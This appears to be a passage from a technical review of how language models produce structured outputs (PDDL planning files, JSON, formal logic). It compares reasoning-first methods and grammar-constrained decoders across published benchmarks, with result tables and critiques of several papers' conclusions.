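*Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, by Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, presented at the same 2026 conference, tested whether a different procedure helps. Nine models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote domain files for about 100 domains. They wrote each file in one pass, one action at a time, or with separate requests for each action's parameters, preconditions and effects. A checker then reported errors, and the model had up to three chances to correct them.

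| Procedure | Passed the checker at first | Passed after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file in one pass | 32.4% | 87.0% |
| One action at a time | 64.9% | 93.3% |
| Parts of each action | 61.1% | 92.7% |

Writing the files in smaller pieces doubled the initial pass rate, but corrections then removed most of the difference. Clear error messages helped. With a checker that named the faulty argument and line, 91% of the files that o3-mini wrote all at once passed after corrections, compared with 84% in an earlier study that used a different checker.

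The corrections mainly removed syntax errors. In one-pass files, these fell from 531 to 88 across all models, while semantic errors rose from 40 to 58. The checker reports one problem at a time, so fixing a syntax error can reveal a semantic error that was not reported before. "Semantic" here has a narrow sense that covers errors such as giving a crate to a predicate that expects a surface. The checker can find these errors without any information about what the user wanted.

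Tantakoun and colleagues measured the content of each file by comparing it with a reference. They used the *F1 score*, which is high only if the file contains most of the right conditions and few wrong ones. Corrections raised the score for preconditions in one-pass files from 23 to 57 out of 100. But files that failed the checker appear to count as zero, so most of this rise reflects more files passing. Among files that passed, the score works out at about 71 before corrections and 66 after, so the repaired files were usable but probably a little less accurate than those that passed at the first attempt.

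Preconditions scored lower than effects in all three procedures. The researchers suggest that descriptions usually state what an action does but leave its requirements implicit. The missing facts in Huang and Zhang's logistics problems are consistent with this explanation.

Writing actions separately can also introduce inconsistencies. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) gives the example of a model that defined both `tile-clear` and `tile-free` for the same fact. If one action makes a tile clear and the next requires it to be free, the planner cannot connect them, even though each action looks right on its own. To avoid this, the paper keeps a shared list of predicates and reuses it for every action.

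### A menu of permitted steps

*Formal-LLM* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) prevents malformed plans by letting the model choose only from permitted steps. A developer writes the rules as an *automaton*, a machine that moves between states and permits only certain moves from each. At every step, the software turns the permitted moves into a numbered list, and the model replies with a number. If the choices lead to a dead end, the software goes back and tries another branch. Constrained decoding usually needs access to the model's token probabilities, but this method needs only the model's replies, so it also works with closed models.

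One set of tasks requires a chain of image and text tools, for example to restore a grey photograph. When the model chooses an input for a tool that sharpens images, it picks from a list that contains the original photograph and the outputs of four other image tools, but not the output of a translation tool, which is text. The average scores below measure how closely the final image or text matches the desired one.

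| Model | Executable, with worked examples | Executable, with automaton | Average score, with worked examples | Average score, with automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71% | 100% | 0.335 | 0.485 |
| Claude 2 | 47% | 100% | 0.377 | 0.542 |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 100% | 0.466 | 0.491 |

On average, correctness rose along with executability, but it rose very little for GPT-4. On tasks that end in text, GPT-4's score fell from 0.631 to 0.510, possibly because the automaton version had no worked examples in its prompt. When neither prompt had examples, adding the automaton more than doubled every model's average score.

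Li and colleagues state that the automaton cannot guarantee a good plan, and their travel-planning test confirms this. GPT-4 delivered a plan for 93.1% of requests without the automaton and for 100% with it. The share of plans that met every constraint rose from 0.6% to 9.2%. The automaton did not cover every constraint, so more than 90% of the plans delivered with it still broke at least one.

Rules can also omit constraints that people take for granted. When asked to fit a day's activities between 10:00 and 20:00, GPT-4 scheduled homework until 23:00 without the automaton. With it, GPT-4 stayed within those hours but, within the rules, scheduled breakfast at 11:00, after an hour of house cleaning, and lunch at 15:00.

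### Training on valid behaviour trees

In *MinionsLLM*, Garcia Rincon and Ferrante (2025) wanted small models to control simulated robots through *behaviour trees*, which arrange checks and actions in branches, such as "if you detect a good part, pick it up". The robots had to find good parts, clear away scrap, or do both and deliver everything to the right place. The models learn the behaviour-tree format from examples, and nothing enforces it during generation.

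The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models of three sizes on two sets of artificial examples. Every tree in both sets followed the grammar. For Method A, a program filled each tree with random checks and actions, and a language model then described the filled tree as a task. For Method B, a language model received the empty tree, generated a suitable task, and filled in the tree to fit that task.

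| Average over three model sizes | Before training | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid trees | 39.5% | 85.2% | 92.6% |
| Task score | 15.8% | 26.5% | 48.8% |

Training on random trees taught the format almost as well as training on sensible ones, with validity 7 points lower, but the task score was 22 points lower. Training on valid examples was therefore not enough to teach a model what to do.

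For the largest model, Method A raised validity from 59% to 89% but the task score only from 31% to 33%. On the task that combined both jobs, the number of the model's trees that got robots to pick up parts fell from five of nine (56%) to two of nine (22%). With only nine trees per model and task, this drop could easily be due to chance.

The task score also counts partial success. Robots often picked up parts, but no model, trained or not, produced a tree that delivered a part. Correctness rose along with validity only for the simplest step of the work.

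### Simpler languages for the model to write

Another remedy is to let the model write in a format easier than PDDL. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) compared PDDL 2.1, a version that can represent time, with the input for CP-SAT, a scheduling program. In a CP-SAT description, the model lists each action's duration, the actions that must come before it, and the available resources. In PDDL, it has to express the same order through predicates and effects. The models captured 99% of the required dependencies between actions in CP-SAT descriptions and 10% in PDDL. PDDL could represent many of the same problems once the structure was explicit, so its expressive power was not the main obstacle.

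*Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) tested the idea on questions about program code, such as how a user's input reaches a database. Answering them normally takes a query in CPGQL, a specialised language that models have rarely seen. The model either wrote the query itself or filled in a short JSON object with the type of query, the start and end of the data's path, and the columns to return. Ordinary code then turned the object into CPGQL. Either way, the model had three attempts, with error messages in between. The table gives percentages of 60 trials per model, from 20 tasks.

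| Model | Query: right | Query: ran but wrong | JSON: right | JSON: ran but wrong | JSON: did not run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.3 | 55.0 | 58.3 | 41.7 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0 | 70.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7 | 68.3 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0 | 70.0 | 35.0 | 18.3 | 46.7 |

Nearly all of the two large models' outputs ran in both versions, so their gain of 15 to 25 points came almost entirely from more correct content. For the small models, correctness rose by only 3 to 5 points and far fewer outputs ran. This result is better than it looks, because their direct queries had almost always run but usually returned the wrong answer. With JSON, many of those silent errors became rejections that a program could detect.

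The JSON schema had an advantage because Narasimhan designed it to cover all the benchmark's tasks. A question outside the schema would need new code. For Qwen 2.5 72B, eight of the nine additional correct answers came from questions about data flow, for which the schema has dedicated fields. Accuracy did not improve on questions that combined several kinds of analysis.

Saraiva and Kirste applied a similar approach to planning. The domain file already existed, and the model described each problem through tool calls that declared objects, initial conditions and goals. Planning software rejected declarations that conflicted with the domain, such as a goal about an object that did not exist, and stored the rest. For comparison, the model also wrote the whole problem file in PDDL. Two open-weight models attempted 2,550 problems both ways.

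| Model | Wrong descriptions, PDDL | Wrong descriptions, tool calls | Failed plans, tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 7.06% | 0.24% | 0.08% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 5.53% | 0.59% | 0.47% |

A description counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so content improved here too. The models made errors more often on longer problems when they wrote PDDL, but not when they used tool calls. The task was fairly easy, because most descriptions came from rigid templates and the models did not have to work out how the actions behave.

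The software's checks are a more likely cause of the improvement than building the problem in small steps. The small steps do not seem necessary, because GPT-OSS often declared a complete problem in a single call, and runs that did so at least once were right 99.5% of the time. The checks rejected 1,612 of 92,845 calls, and 43% of the rejected calls would have made the description wrong. The software could catch these errors without access to the right answer because an error of content often also contradicted the domain. The JSON format of the calls may also have helped, and the experiment does not separate its effect from that of the checks.

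Tool calls did not help in Narasimhan's study. A third version let the model explore the code through tools and write its own final answer. It scored 25% with Qwen 2.5 72B, less than half the score of the JSON version, and used about eight times as many tokens. The model had to choose each analysis, interpret the result and write the answer, and a mistake at any stage could make the answer wrong. Saraiva and Kirste's models only had to describe the problem, which a planner then solved.

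## Trials of reasoning first and formatting afterwards

A planner can take over the hard part of a planning problem, but in most tasks the model has to both find the answer and format it. It can still find the answer first and format it afterwards. Suppose a customer paid $24 for a 30-day subscription and cancels with nine days unused. The refund is 24 ÷ 30 × 9 = $7.20. A model that has to start with the refund call must write the amount without any working. If it does the calculation in ordinary text first, it only has to copy 7.20 into the call.

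### Ways to separate the two jobs

The most direct method uses two calls. The first contains the question and doesn't mention a format. The second contains the free-form answer and the schema, with an instruction to convert one to the other. A cheaper model can handle the second call. The example code in *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulating groups of language-model agents, uses GPT-4.1 mini for this step. If the first answer already has a regular layout, ordinary code can convert it, as in Ray's "delayed packaging" of calendar calls.

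Reasoning models can separate reasoning from formatting within one call. They write hidden reasoning, which the program doesn't use, and then a visible answer. The software can leave the mask off until the reasoning ends, but the request for a format is in the prompt from the start.

A developer can also put a free-text reasoning field before the answer field in the schema. This works with any model, but the reasoning has to be a valid JSON string, so the model must escape any quotation marks and line breaks in it.

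Other methods change the decoder. Some apply the mask only after the model writes a certain marker. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) uses a separate module for formatting, which estimates at each step how likely the finished output is to comply with the format and adjusts the token probabilities accordingly. Because it uses this estimate, the method is closer to conditioning than to masking.

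### A second call, or hidden reasoning

Tam and colleagues' 2024 study already included a second call, which converted prose answers into the required format. Most models scored almost the same before and after conversion, as expected, since both scores came from the same answers. Llama-3-8B scored slightly lower after conversion because this step sometimes introduced errors.

Lee and colleagues tested both a second call and hidden reasoning on their six open-weight models. For each task, the table shows how many of the 24 combinations of model and format had a significant change in accuracy compared with a single call without hidden reasoning.

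| Task | Better with a second call | Better with hidden reasoning | Worse with hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19 | 22 | 0 |
| Science | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Logic puzzles | 13 | 13 | 8 |
| All | 42 of 72 | 43 of 72 | 11 of 72 |

Accuracy rose by an average of 6.8 points with a second call and 9.2 points with hidden reasoning. The second call made only 2 of the 72 combinations significantly worse.

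Both averages include gains unrelated to the format tax, because hidden reasoning also improves answers in prose, where it raised Qwen3-32B's mathematics score from 84.4% to 93.7%, for example. A better test compares prose with the required format when the model uses hidden reasoning in both. The largest average loss for any model on any task was 11 points without hidden reasoning and 3 points with it, so hidden reasoning did remove most of the format tax.

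The second call sometimes scored higher than the prose answer it was converting. Qwen3-8B's science score was 7 points above its prose baseline, which copying alone can't explain. The second prompt repeated the question and allowed another 8,192 tokens, so the model could finish or replace a poor first answer.

The 11 losses from hidden reasoning probably have little to do with formats. The averages suggest that all eight losses on logic puzzles came from the two Olmo models, in four formats each. Those models also did worse in prose when they reasoned first, with Olmo-3-7B falling from 69.3% to 51.7%. The limit of 8,192 tokens included the hidden reasoning, so many responses may have reached it before giving an answer.

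The results were different for writing, where the quality of Qwen3-32B's prose fell 7.8 points when the model wrote directly in LaTeX, but only 0.9 points when it converted a finished text. With hidden reasoning and a single call, the quality fell 9.4 points. A plan in the hidden reasoning evidently doesn't replace a finished draft, since the model still has to write the sentences inside the markup.

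Lee and colleagues again gave credit for right answers in invalid outputs, so a program might not be able to use every answer they counted as correct. But the second call also helped when the mask enforced the format. With the mask on and the grammar and examples in the prompt, Qwen3-32B's mathematics score in JSON was 9.8 points below its prose score with one call and 1.0 point above it with two.

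However, conversion can lower scores sharply. Qwen3-8B scored 36 points below its prose baseline on the logic puzzles when the second prompt described LaTeX with a grammar but no examples, and 4.5 points above the baseline when the prompt had examples instead. In mathematics after hidden reasoning, Olmo-3.1-32B lost 13 to 22 points in XML, Markdown and LaTeX when the second prompt included the grammar, and at most one point when the prompt had only examples. A developer who adds a converter should therefore test its prompt separately, and examples seem safer than a formal grammar.

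### Delaying the format within one response

As a cheaper alternative to a second call, Fan used a single prompt that told the model to solve the problem in natural language and then, after a separator, rewrite the solution as JSON. Fan reports that this recovered about 80% of the accuracy that Claude Haiku 4.5 had lost with the full schema, and 87% of what GPT-4o-mini had lost.

But the delayed prompt also specified a much smaller object, with three fields (a restatement of the problem, the steps and the answer) instead of the dozens in the full schema. The closest schema that Fan tested without a delay had fields for an approach, steps and an answer.

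| Model | Prose | Full schema at once | Short schema at once | Short schema, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 47.1% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 42.0% | 54.3% | 58.3% |

The scores for the short schema without the delay come from a separate batch, so small differences mean little. For Haiku, shortening the schema accounts for the whole recovery, and the delay may not have helped at all. For GPT-4o-mini, the shorter schema accounts for about half the recovery and the delay perhaps for the rest. The figures of 80% and 87% therefore overstate the delay's effect.

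In Fan's tests of function calls, GPT-4o-mini solved only 10% of the hard mathematics problems when it had to call a function immediately, but 59% when it could reason in one turn and make the call in the next. It solved 60% in prose. GPT-4o solved 51% with two turns and 56% in prose, and Haiku solved 86% and 87%. An extra turn is probably well worth adding when a call needs several steps of calculation.

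### Switching the mask on partway

Banerjee and colleagues based a decoder, also called CRANE, on their theorem about room to reason. The prompt and its examples teach the model to write formulas between `<<` and `>>`. The model starts without a mask. After `<<`, the decoder masks any token that doesn't fit the formula grammar, and it removes the mask once `>>` closes the formula. The model can therefore switch between text and formulas many times before it gives its final formula.

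On word problems with formulas as answers, nine models scored 3 to 18 points higher with CRANE than with the grammar enforced throughout. Most of this gain probably comes from CRANE's longer outputs, which averaged 131 to 269 tokens, compared with 17 to 36 for fully constrained outputs, depending on the model.

The comparison with free reasoning and no grammar shows the mask's effect more clearly, because those outputs were almost as long as CRANE's. CRANE scored 2 to 10 points higher, and 88% to 100% of its answers parsed, compared with 82% to 95% without the grammar. Some models fell short of 100% with CRANE, perhaps because nothing forces a model to write the opening marker.

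In a second test, three models translated statements into formal logic. The grammar allowed comments, so even the fully constrained models could reason in them, and their outputs were about as long as CRANE's or longer. CRANE still scored 3 to 7 percentage points higher, or 6 to 14 more problems out of 203. This is modest evidence that models reason better in free text than in a field inside the grammar, even when both offer enough space.

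The markers can also restrict a model's reasoning. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) object that CRANE applies the grammar to every intermediate formula, so a model can't use a function such as `round()` in its working if the answer grammar forbids it. Their own method, In-Writing, turns the mask on once and keeps it on until the JSON object is complete.

The choice of trigger greatly affects accuracy. The first version switched the mask on at an opening brace or at the special token with which a model ends its response. But a model may write a brace in the middle of a calculation, and the software then forces it to answer at once. Qwen3.5-9B scored 61.9% on primary-school word problems with this version and 93.4% with the end token as the only trigger. The end-token version never interrupts the reasoning, because the software waits for the end token,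 discards it and makes the model write the JSON object instead.

In one example, Llama-3-8B had to work out who Bob was dancing with after several partner swaps and answer with a letter. It reasoned in prose and ended with "Helga!", which was the right person but not a letter. The mask then made it add an object with the answer "A", the letter for Helga.

The prose baseline contains the same reasoning, so any improvement over it comes from extracting the answer. Qwen3-4B's score on the word problems rose from 62.7% to 88.8%, largely because only 71% of its prose responses contained the phrase the scoring program searched for. In-Writing made correct but invalid answers usable by adding 5 to 20 tokens.

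Nguyen and colleagues also compared In-Writing with a second call to a larger model, Qwen3-32B. On the word problems, In-Writing scored only 0.5 to 2.5 points higher for the seven newer models. The gap reached 11 points on the task of joining last letters, partly because the mask blocks spaces between the letters. The largest gap, 27 points, came from a diagnosis task with Gemma-2-9B that used an older study's converter. In that study's logs, converters sometimes put a polite introduction before the diagnosis. These converters had no mask, and enforcing the schema in the second call would probably have closed much of the gap. The results therefore don't show that one call is better than two.

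The reported advantage over CRANE, of up to 32 points, is even less certain. Banerjee and colleagues used a program to check whether each formula was equivalent to the reference. Nguyen and colleagues marked their own outputs by hand and accepted different kinds of division and rounding as equivalent, because they found errors in the references. They compared their scores with CRANE's published scores without re-marking CRANE's outputs.

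### Drafting first and masking afterwards

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* combines a second call with a mask, and calls the method *draft-conditioned constrained decoding*. Its justification starts from the fact that a mask makes the smallest change at each step that removes the forbidden tokens. Mathematicians call such a move to the nearest permitted point a *projection*. A masked output is a series of projections, and their costs add up:

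```
total change = average, over masked outputs, of Σ_t (−ln Z_t)
```

The schema determines which tokens are permitted at step t, but their combined probability, Z_t, also depends on the preceding text. A draft in the context can raise Z_t at many steps and so reduce the total.

The method has three steps:

1. The model answers the question freely.
2. The same model, or a smaller one, reads the question and the draft and writes the structured output under the mask.
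3. If there are several drafts, the software can repeat step 2 for each and keep the output with the highest sum of ln Z_t.

The paper illustrates this with the question "If 3(2x − 1) = 81, what is x?" and a schema that has only an answer field. With masking alone, the model has to begin with a brace, although it gives a word such as "Ok" a higher probability. It then gives 27, the intermediate value of 2x − 1, a probability of 0.46 and returns it as the answer. In a free draft, the model can continue from 2x − 1 = 27 to 2x = 28 and x = 14. With the draft in its context, it gives 14 a probability of almost 1, and the masked output is `{"answer": "14"}`.

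The model in this example lacked room to finish the calculation, which explains the result without projection. Suppose the opening brace has a probability of 0.01 without the draft and 0.9 with it. The negative log probability of that step then falls from 4.6 to 0.1. But every valid output starts with the brace, so forcing it doesn't favour 27 over 14. A large total change therefore needn't mean that the mask made the answer worse.

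The paper also proves that if the total change is D and scores run from 0 to 1, masking can change the expected score by at most √(D/2). This bound is somewhat useful for D = 0.1, where it is 0.22, but not for D = 4.6, where it is 1.5, because the expected score can't change by more than 1 anyway.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. They tested six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on four sets of problems, and counted an output as a success only if it was both valid and correct. Drafting first scored higher than masking alone in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.6 points. The table shows the results on MATH-500.

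| Model | Right in the free draft | Valid and right, masking alone | Valid and right, draft first | Correct drafts that stayed correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.0% | 38.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.2% | 33.4% | 46.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4% | 43.6% | 52.8% | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.0% | 47.6% | 58.6% | not reported |

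The schema for these problems has a list of steps before the answer, so the models had room to reason even with masking alone. Lack of room therefore can't be the whole explanation here, as it could be in the example with x.

The last column shows that when the 7B model's draft was correct, its final object was still wrong or invalid about a quarter of the time. The model corrected wrong drafts only 1.3% of the time. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, by contrast, a second call caused almost no loss in mathematics.

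LaTeX may explain part of the difference. JSON uses the backslash to start its own codes, such as `\f` for a page break. A decoder that enforces JSON therefore accepts `\frac{1}{2}` in a string, but a program reads it as a page break followed by `rac{1}{2}`. The decoder blocks `\sqrt` because `\s` is not a JSON code. The model has to double each backslash to get the right content. The language model that graded the answers for Lee and colleagues would probably not penalize most of these errors. This might also help explain why the draft paper attributes most of the accuracy lost on these problems to the mask, while Lee and colleagues attribute it mostly to the prompt.

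Copying errors occur with plain numbers too. In one response printed by Nguyen and colleagues, the reasoning ends with $52,500 but the JSON object contains "52", possibly because the schema's pattern for numbers allowed no comma. The $52,500 was already wrong, so the copying error didn't change the score, but a program that issued refunds from the object would have paid $52 instead of $52,500. A harness can catch some of these errors by checking that the number in the object also appears at the end of the reasoning.

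### Tokens and time

A method that lets a model write more should be compared with a baseline that can write as much. The draft paper did this by giving both methods the same total number of tokens and splitting the draft method's tokens equally between its two steps.

| Model | Token budget | Masking alone | Draft first | Gain without a matched budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 900 | 6.4% | 15.8% | 13.8 points |
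| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 600 | 14.0% | 17.4% | 23.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 900 | 28.6% | 32.2% | 6.4 points |

The 1.5B model's gain shrank from 23.2 points to 3.4. This test somewhat disadvantages drafting, though, because it leaves only 300 tokens for that model's draft. Masking alone had enough tokens, since it scored about the same with the limited budget as without it.

One test used repeated sampling to give masking more tokens. Averaged over the models, taking the most common of 13 masked answers raised accuracy from 64% to 73% on primary-school problems and from 29% to 37% on MATH-500. A single draft followed by a single masked output scored 78% and 42%. Thirteen masked answers almost certainly use far more tokens than one draft and its conversion, so extra tokens alone don't explain the advantage of drafting.

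The extra delay depends on the setup. On one graphics processor handling many requests together, drafting first took 13% longer than masking alone for the 7B model and 46% longer for the 1.5B model. Lee and colleagues estimate that a second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. Two calls in a row matter more when a user is waiting for a reply than when a system processes documents overnight. A small converter can reduce the delay. In the draft paper, a 7B model with a 1.5B converter did better on primary-school problems than a 14B model with masking alone.

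### Models that already reason

Many current models already reason in a separate phase before they answer. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a second call to format the answer then has little format tax left to remove. Adding one still raised the open-weight models' scores by 7 to 15 points in science and 9 to 14 on logic puzzles, compared with prose answers given after hidden reasoning. Copying a complete answer into a new format can't improve it, so the second call probably helped by answering where the model had reached the token limit while still reasoning. A higher limit might have done the same.

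The CRANE experiments provide little evidence about this case. They included four reasoning models but limited each response to a word problem to 600 tokens, and the models averaged fewer than 270. Without such a limit, reasoning models often write thousands of tokens.

The evidence for the strongest model in these studies, Claude Opus 4.7, is limited. In Fan's AIME test, extended thinking (Anthropic's name for hidden reasoning) raised the model's JSON score from 91.0% to 94.7%, a gain of five problems out of 133. The model scored 96.2% in prose without extended thinking, so the remaining gap of 1.5 points does not reliably measure the tax. A proper comparison would need a prose run with extended thinking on the same problems.

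## Trials of decoders that enforce a grammar

A model that reasons first still has to write the final object, often under a mask. Decoders differ a lot in how fast they compute that mask and which schemas they support, and they also differ in how much they change what the model would have written.

### How a decoder computes its mask

Before generation starts, the decoder compiles the schema into a grammar, and the grammar into a *pushdown automaton*, a state machine with a stack. Each grammar rule becomes a small state machine, and the stack records which rules are unfinished. If a refund call has reached `{"order_id": "70412`, the stack shows that the text is inside a string, the first value in an object. The string can end here, but the object must continue because the schema also requires an amount.

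A model's tokens don't correspond one-to-one with the symbols of the grammar. One token may contain `",`, which ends the string and leads on to the next field, while another may contain `"}`, which ends both the string and the object. If the object still needs another field, only the first is valid, although both begin with a quotation mark. The simplest solution is to run every token's characters through the automaton, but Llama 3.1 has 128,000 tokens. In *XGrammar*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) tried this and found that each mask took 66 milliseconds, about ten times as long as the model needed to produce a token on a fast graphics processor.

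Their decoder, XGrammar, avoids most of this work by sorting the tokens in advance. For most tokens, the top of the stack is enough to determine whether the token is valid. The token `mug`, for example, is valid inside any free-text string, whatever surrounds the string, so the decoder can store that result in a table. Only tokens that run past the end of the current rule, such as `"}`, depend on the rest of the stack. For JSON and Llama 3.1, there are 1,134 of these, and a further check on what can follow each rule reduces them to 120. These and other optimisations cut the time per mask to 0.018 milliseconds. The CPU also computes the mask while the GPU runs the model, so enforcement raised the time per token only from 6.2 to 6.3 milliseconds.

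*SynCode* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) handles the mismatch with a parser that lists which grammar symbols could come next. The parser also keeps the *remainder*, the last piece of text, whose symbol may still change. For example, `12` may be a complete whole number or the start of `12.5`. The decoder looks up a stored mask for each possible sequence of symbols and combines the masks.

In one example, LLaMA-7B had to write a formula for the area of a triangle in a small language with four functions. Without SynCode's mask, it used `math_area`, which doesn't exist. With the mask, SynCode blocked `_area` after `math`, and the model continued with `_sqrt`, its most likely valid choice. The mask ensures that the model picks a function that exists, but the model still has to use it correctly.

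### Speed and supported schemas

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,558 schemas from real software and tested six decoders on most of them. The table shows, for five of the decoders, the share of schemas each accepted and the share for which it then produced a valid object. The hard schemas have 100 to 500 fields.

| Decoder | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid | Hard schemas: accepted | Hard schemas: valid |
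|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |

OpenAI's service ran its own model and the others ran Llama-3.2-1B, so OpenAI's share of valid objects is not directly comparable with theirs. OpenAI rejected 91% of the hard schemas but produced a valid object for every one it accepted. Outlines accepted almost half of the hard schemas but then mostly ran out of time. Geng and colleagues allowed 40 seconds to compile a schema and another 40 to generate the object.

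A decoder can also accept a schema and enforce only part of it. On the official test suite for JSON Schema, which has 45 categories of features, XGrammar failed to compile a schema in only 3 categories but let invalid objects through in 38. Guidance failed to compile in 25 and let invalid objects through in one. A program should therefore validate the finished object even after a decoder has enforced the schema. Guidance did best on most of the benchmark's measures, but the benchmark comes from the project that develops Guidance. The results date from January 2025. XGrammar's successor, *XGrammar-2* (2026), is designed for agents whose schemas keep changing.

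Enforcing a grammar can save time. With function-call schemas, the model took 15.4 milliseconds per token without enforcement, 6.4 with Guidance and about 30 with llama.cpp or Outlines. Guidance is faster because it doesn't need to run the model where the grammar allows only one continuation. For example, it can insert `"amount":` after the order number in a refund call. Outlines also needed 3.5 seconds to compile a typical schema. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) reports a method that prepares a grammar about 18 times faster than earlier methods.

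### Where enforcement helps

Dong and colleagues report that XGrammar raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B's function calls with the right syntax and types from 62% to 100%. They did not measure whether the calls were semantically correct.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether the answers were correct, using the same model on the three reasoning tasks from the 2024 dispute. Guidance raised accuracy from 50.7% to 54.0% on Last Letter, from 52.6% to 55.9% on swapped objects, and from 80.1% to 83.8% on primary-school word problems. The other three decoders gained between 0 and 3.6 points. The prompts followed Kurt's, which already asked for JSON with a reasoning field, so this comparison shows that enforcement did no harm once the prompt had asked for the format. The gains are small. Guidance's 3.3-point gain on Last Letter amounts to five questions if the test set had 150, as Kurt's did.

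Enforcing a grammar can bring larger gains when an answer must be valid to be correct. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Makes Large Language Models Better Logical Parsers*, Raspanti, Ozcelebi and Holenderski (2025) had 13 instruction-tuned models translate problems into formulas for a solver to work out. The solver does the reasoning, so the model needs little room for it, and a formula that the solver can't parse scores zero. The table shows results on 1,000 arithmetic problems, first without enforcement and then with it.

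| Model | Right, no examples in prompt | Right, five examples | Ran in the solver, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0% → 15% | 18% → 21% | 76% → 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% → 27% | 28% → 35% | 76% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% → 20% | 46% → 47% | 87% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29% → 37% | 56% → 36% | 96% → 99% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 31% → 30% | 51% → 49% | 96% → 100% |

Without examples, most of the models could not produce the required notation from the instructions alone, so the grammar supplied it. With five examples, enforcement lowered the accuracy of all four of the largest models (9 to 27 billion parameters) but of none of the smaller ones. At least 93% of the large models' formulas already ran without enforcement, which left few for it to fix.

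On 204 logic problems, enforcement raised the accuracy of all 13 models when the prompt had no examples, but some of those gains are probably due to chance. The possible answers are true, false and uncertain, so a meaningless formula that runs should be right about a third of the time. Enforcement raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 0% to 19%, but only 57% of its formulas ran, and a third of those were right. Gemma-2-9B's gain, from 23% to 51%, seems real. Of its formulas that ran, 56% were right without enforcement and 57% with it, so enforcement seems to have corrected the formulas' syntax without affecting their meaning.

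Qwen2.5-14B lost 20 points in arithmetic for a different reason, apparently because the grammar ruled out many formulas that the solver would have accepted. As in Ray's calendar test, a mask can't lower accuracy by more than the share of unmasked outputs that break the grammar, provided the prompt stays the same. At least 20% of this model's unmasked outputs must therefore have broken the grammar, yet only 4% failed to run. *Language Models Need Some Space*, a 2026 paper on program code, similarly reports that overly restrictive rules about which programs to accept made models worse at writing code that does what people asked for.

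### Base models and instruction-tuned models

In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) tested 11 models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Some were *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, and others were *instruction-tuned* models, which were trained further to follow requests. They concluded that enforcing a grammar often helps base models but often makes instruction-tuned models worse at generating answers. The effects on multiple-choice questions were mostly smaller.

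The main test is SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers appear in a given passage. An output counts as correct if it contains the answer. The table compares prose outputs with outputs that the decoder forces into a JSON object with one answer field.

| Model | Base: prose | Base: JSON | Tuned: prose | Tuned: JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 42.5% | 59.6% | 75.1% | 72.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.7% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 73.7% |
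| DeepSeek | 75.9% | 53.3% | 68.2% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek Coder | 75.4% | 58.1% | 67.6% | 57.2% |
| OLMo 7B | 72.0% | 38.0% | 59.4% | 50.6% |
| Phi-3 | – | – | 72.8% | 63.2% |

All six tuned models lost accuracy, but so did three of the five base models. The average loss was 10 points for base models and 8 for tuned ones, so these results don't support the claimed contrast between the two groups. Another test, in which the models wrote short biographies, contradicts it. Five of the six tuned models had a larger share of true statements with JSON, though most of them also made far fewer statements.

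The base models depended more on the prompt than the tuned models did. When Schall and de Melo enforced the JSON object but used a prompt written for prose, the base models' average fell from 56% to 15%, while the tuned models' fell only from 62% to 57%. Mistral's base model dropped from 71.5% to 4.6%, but Phi-3 rose from 63.2% to 70.0%. That is close to Phi-3's score in prose, so asking for JSON seems to have caused most of its loss.

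Schall and de Melo attribute the losses to the mask, because models were less confident in the first token of the answer in JSON than in prose. But that token comes after the opening quotation mark of a free-text string, where the grammar blocks hardly any tokens. They also measured confidence only on questions that the model got right in prose and wrong in JSON, so lower confidence in JSON is unsurprising. Adding a `thinking` field before the answer lowered the scores of all 11 models. If the test's limit of 64 tokens still applied, many outputs probably ended before the answer.

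The choice of baseline explains much of the disagreement between these studies. Schall and de Melo compared enforced JSON with prose, so the losses they report include the effect of asking for JSON. Geng and colleagues and Raspanti and colleagues kept the requested format the same and changed only the enforcement. Scoring also matters, because a long prose answer can contain the right words by chance, whereas Raspanti and colleagues gave no credit to anything the solver could not parse. Whether a model is tuned seems less important than how often it breaks the format without enforcement and whether the grammar allows the answers it would otherwise give.

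### Valid text that never becomes an answer

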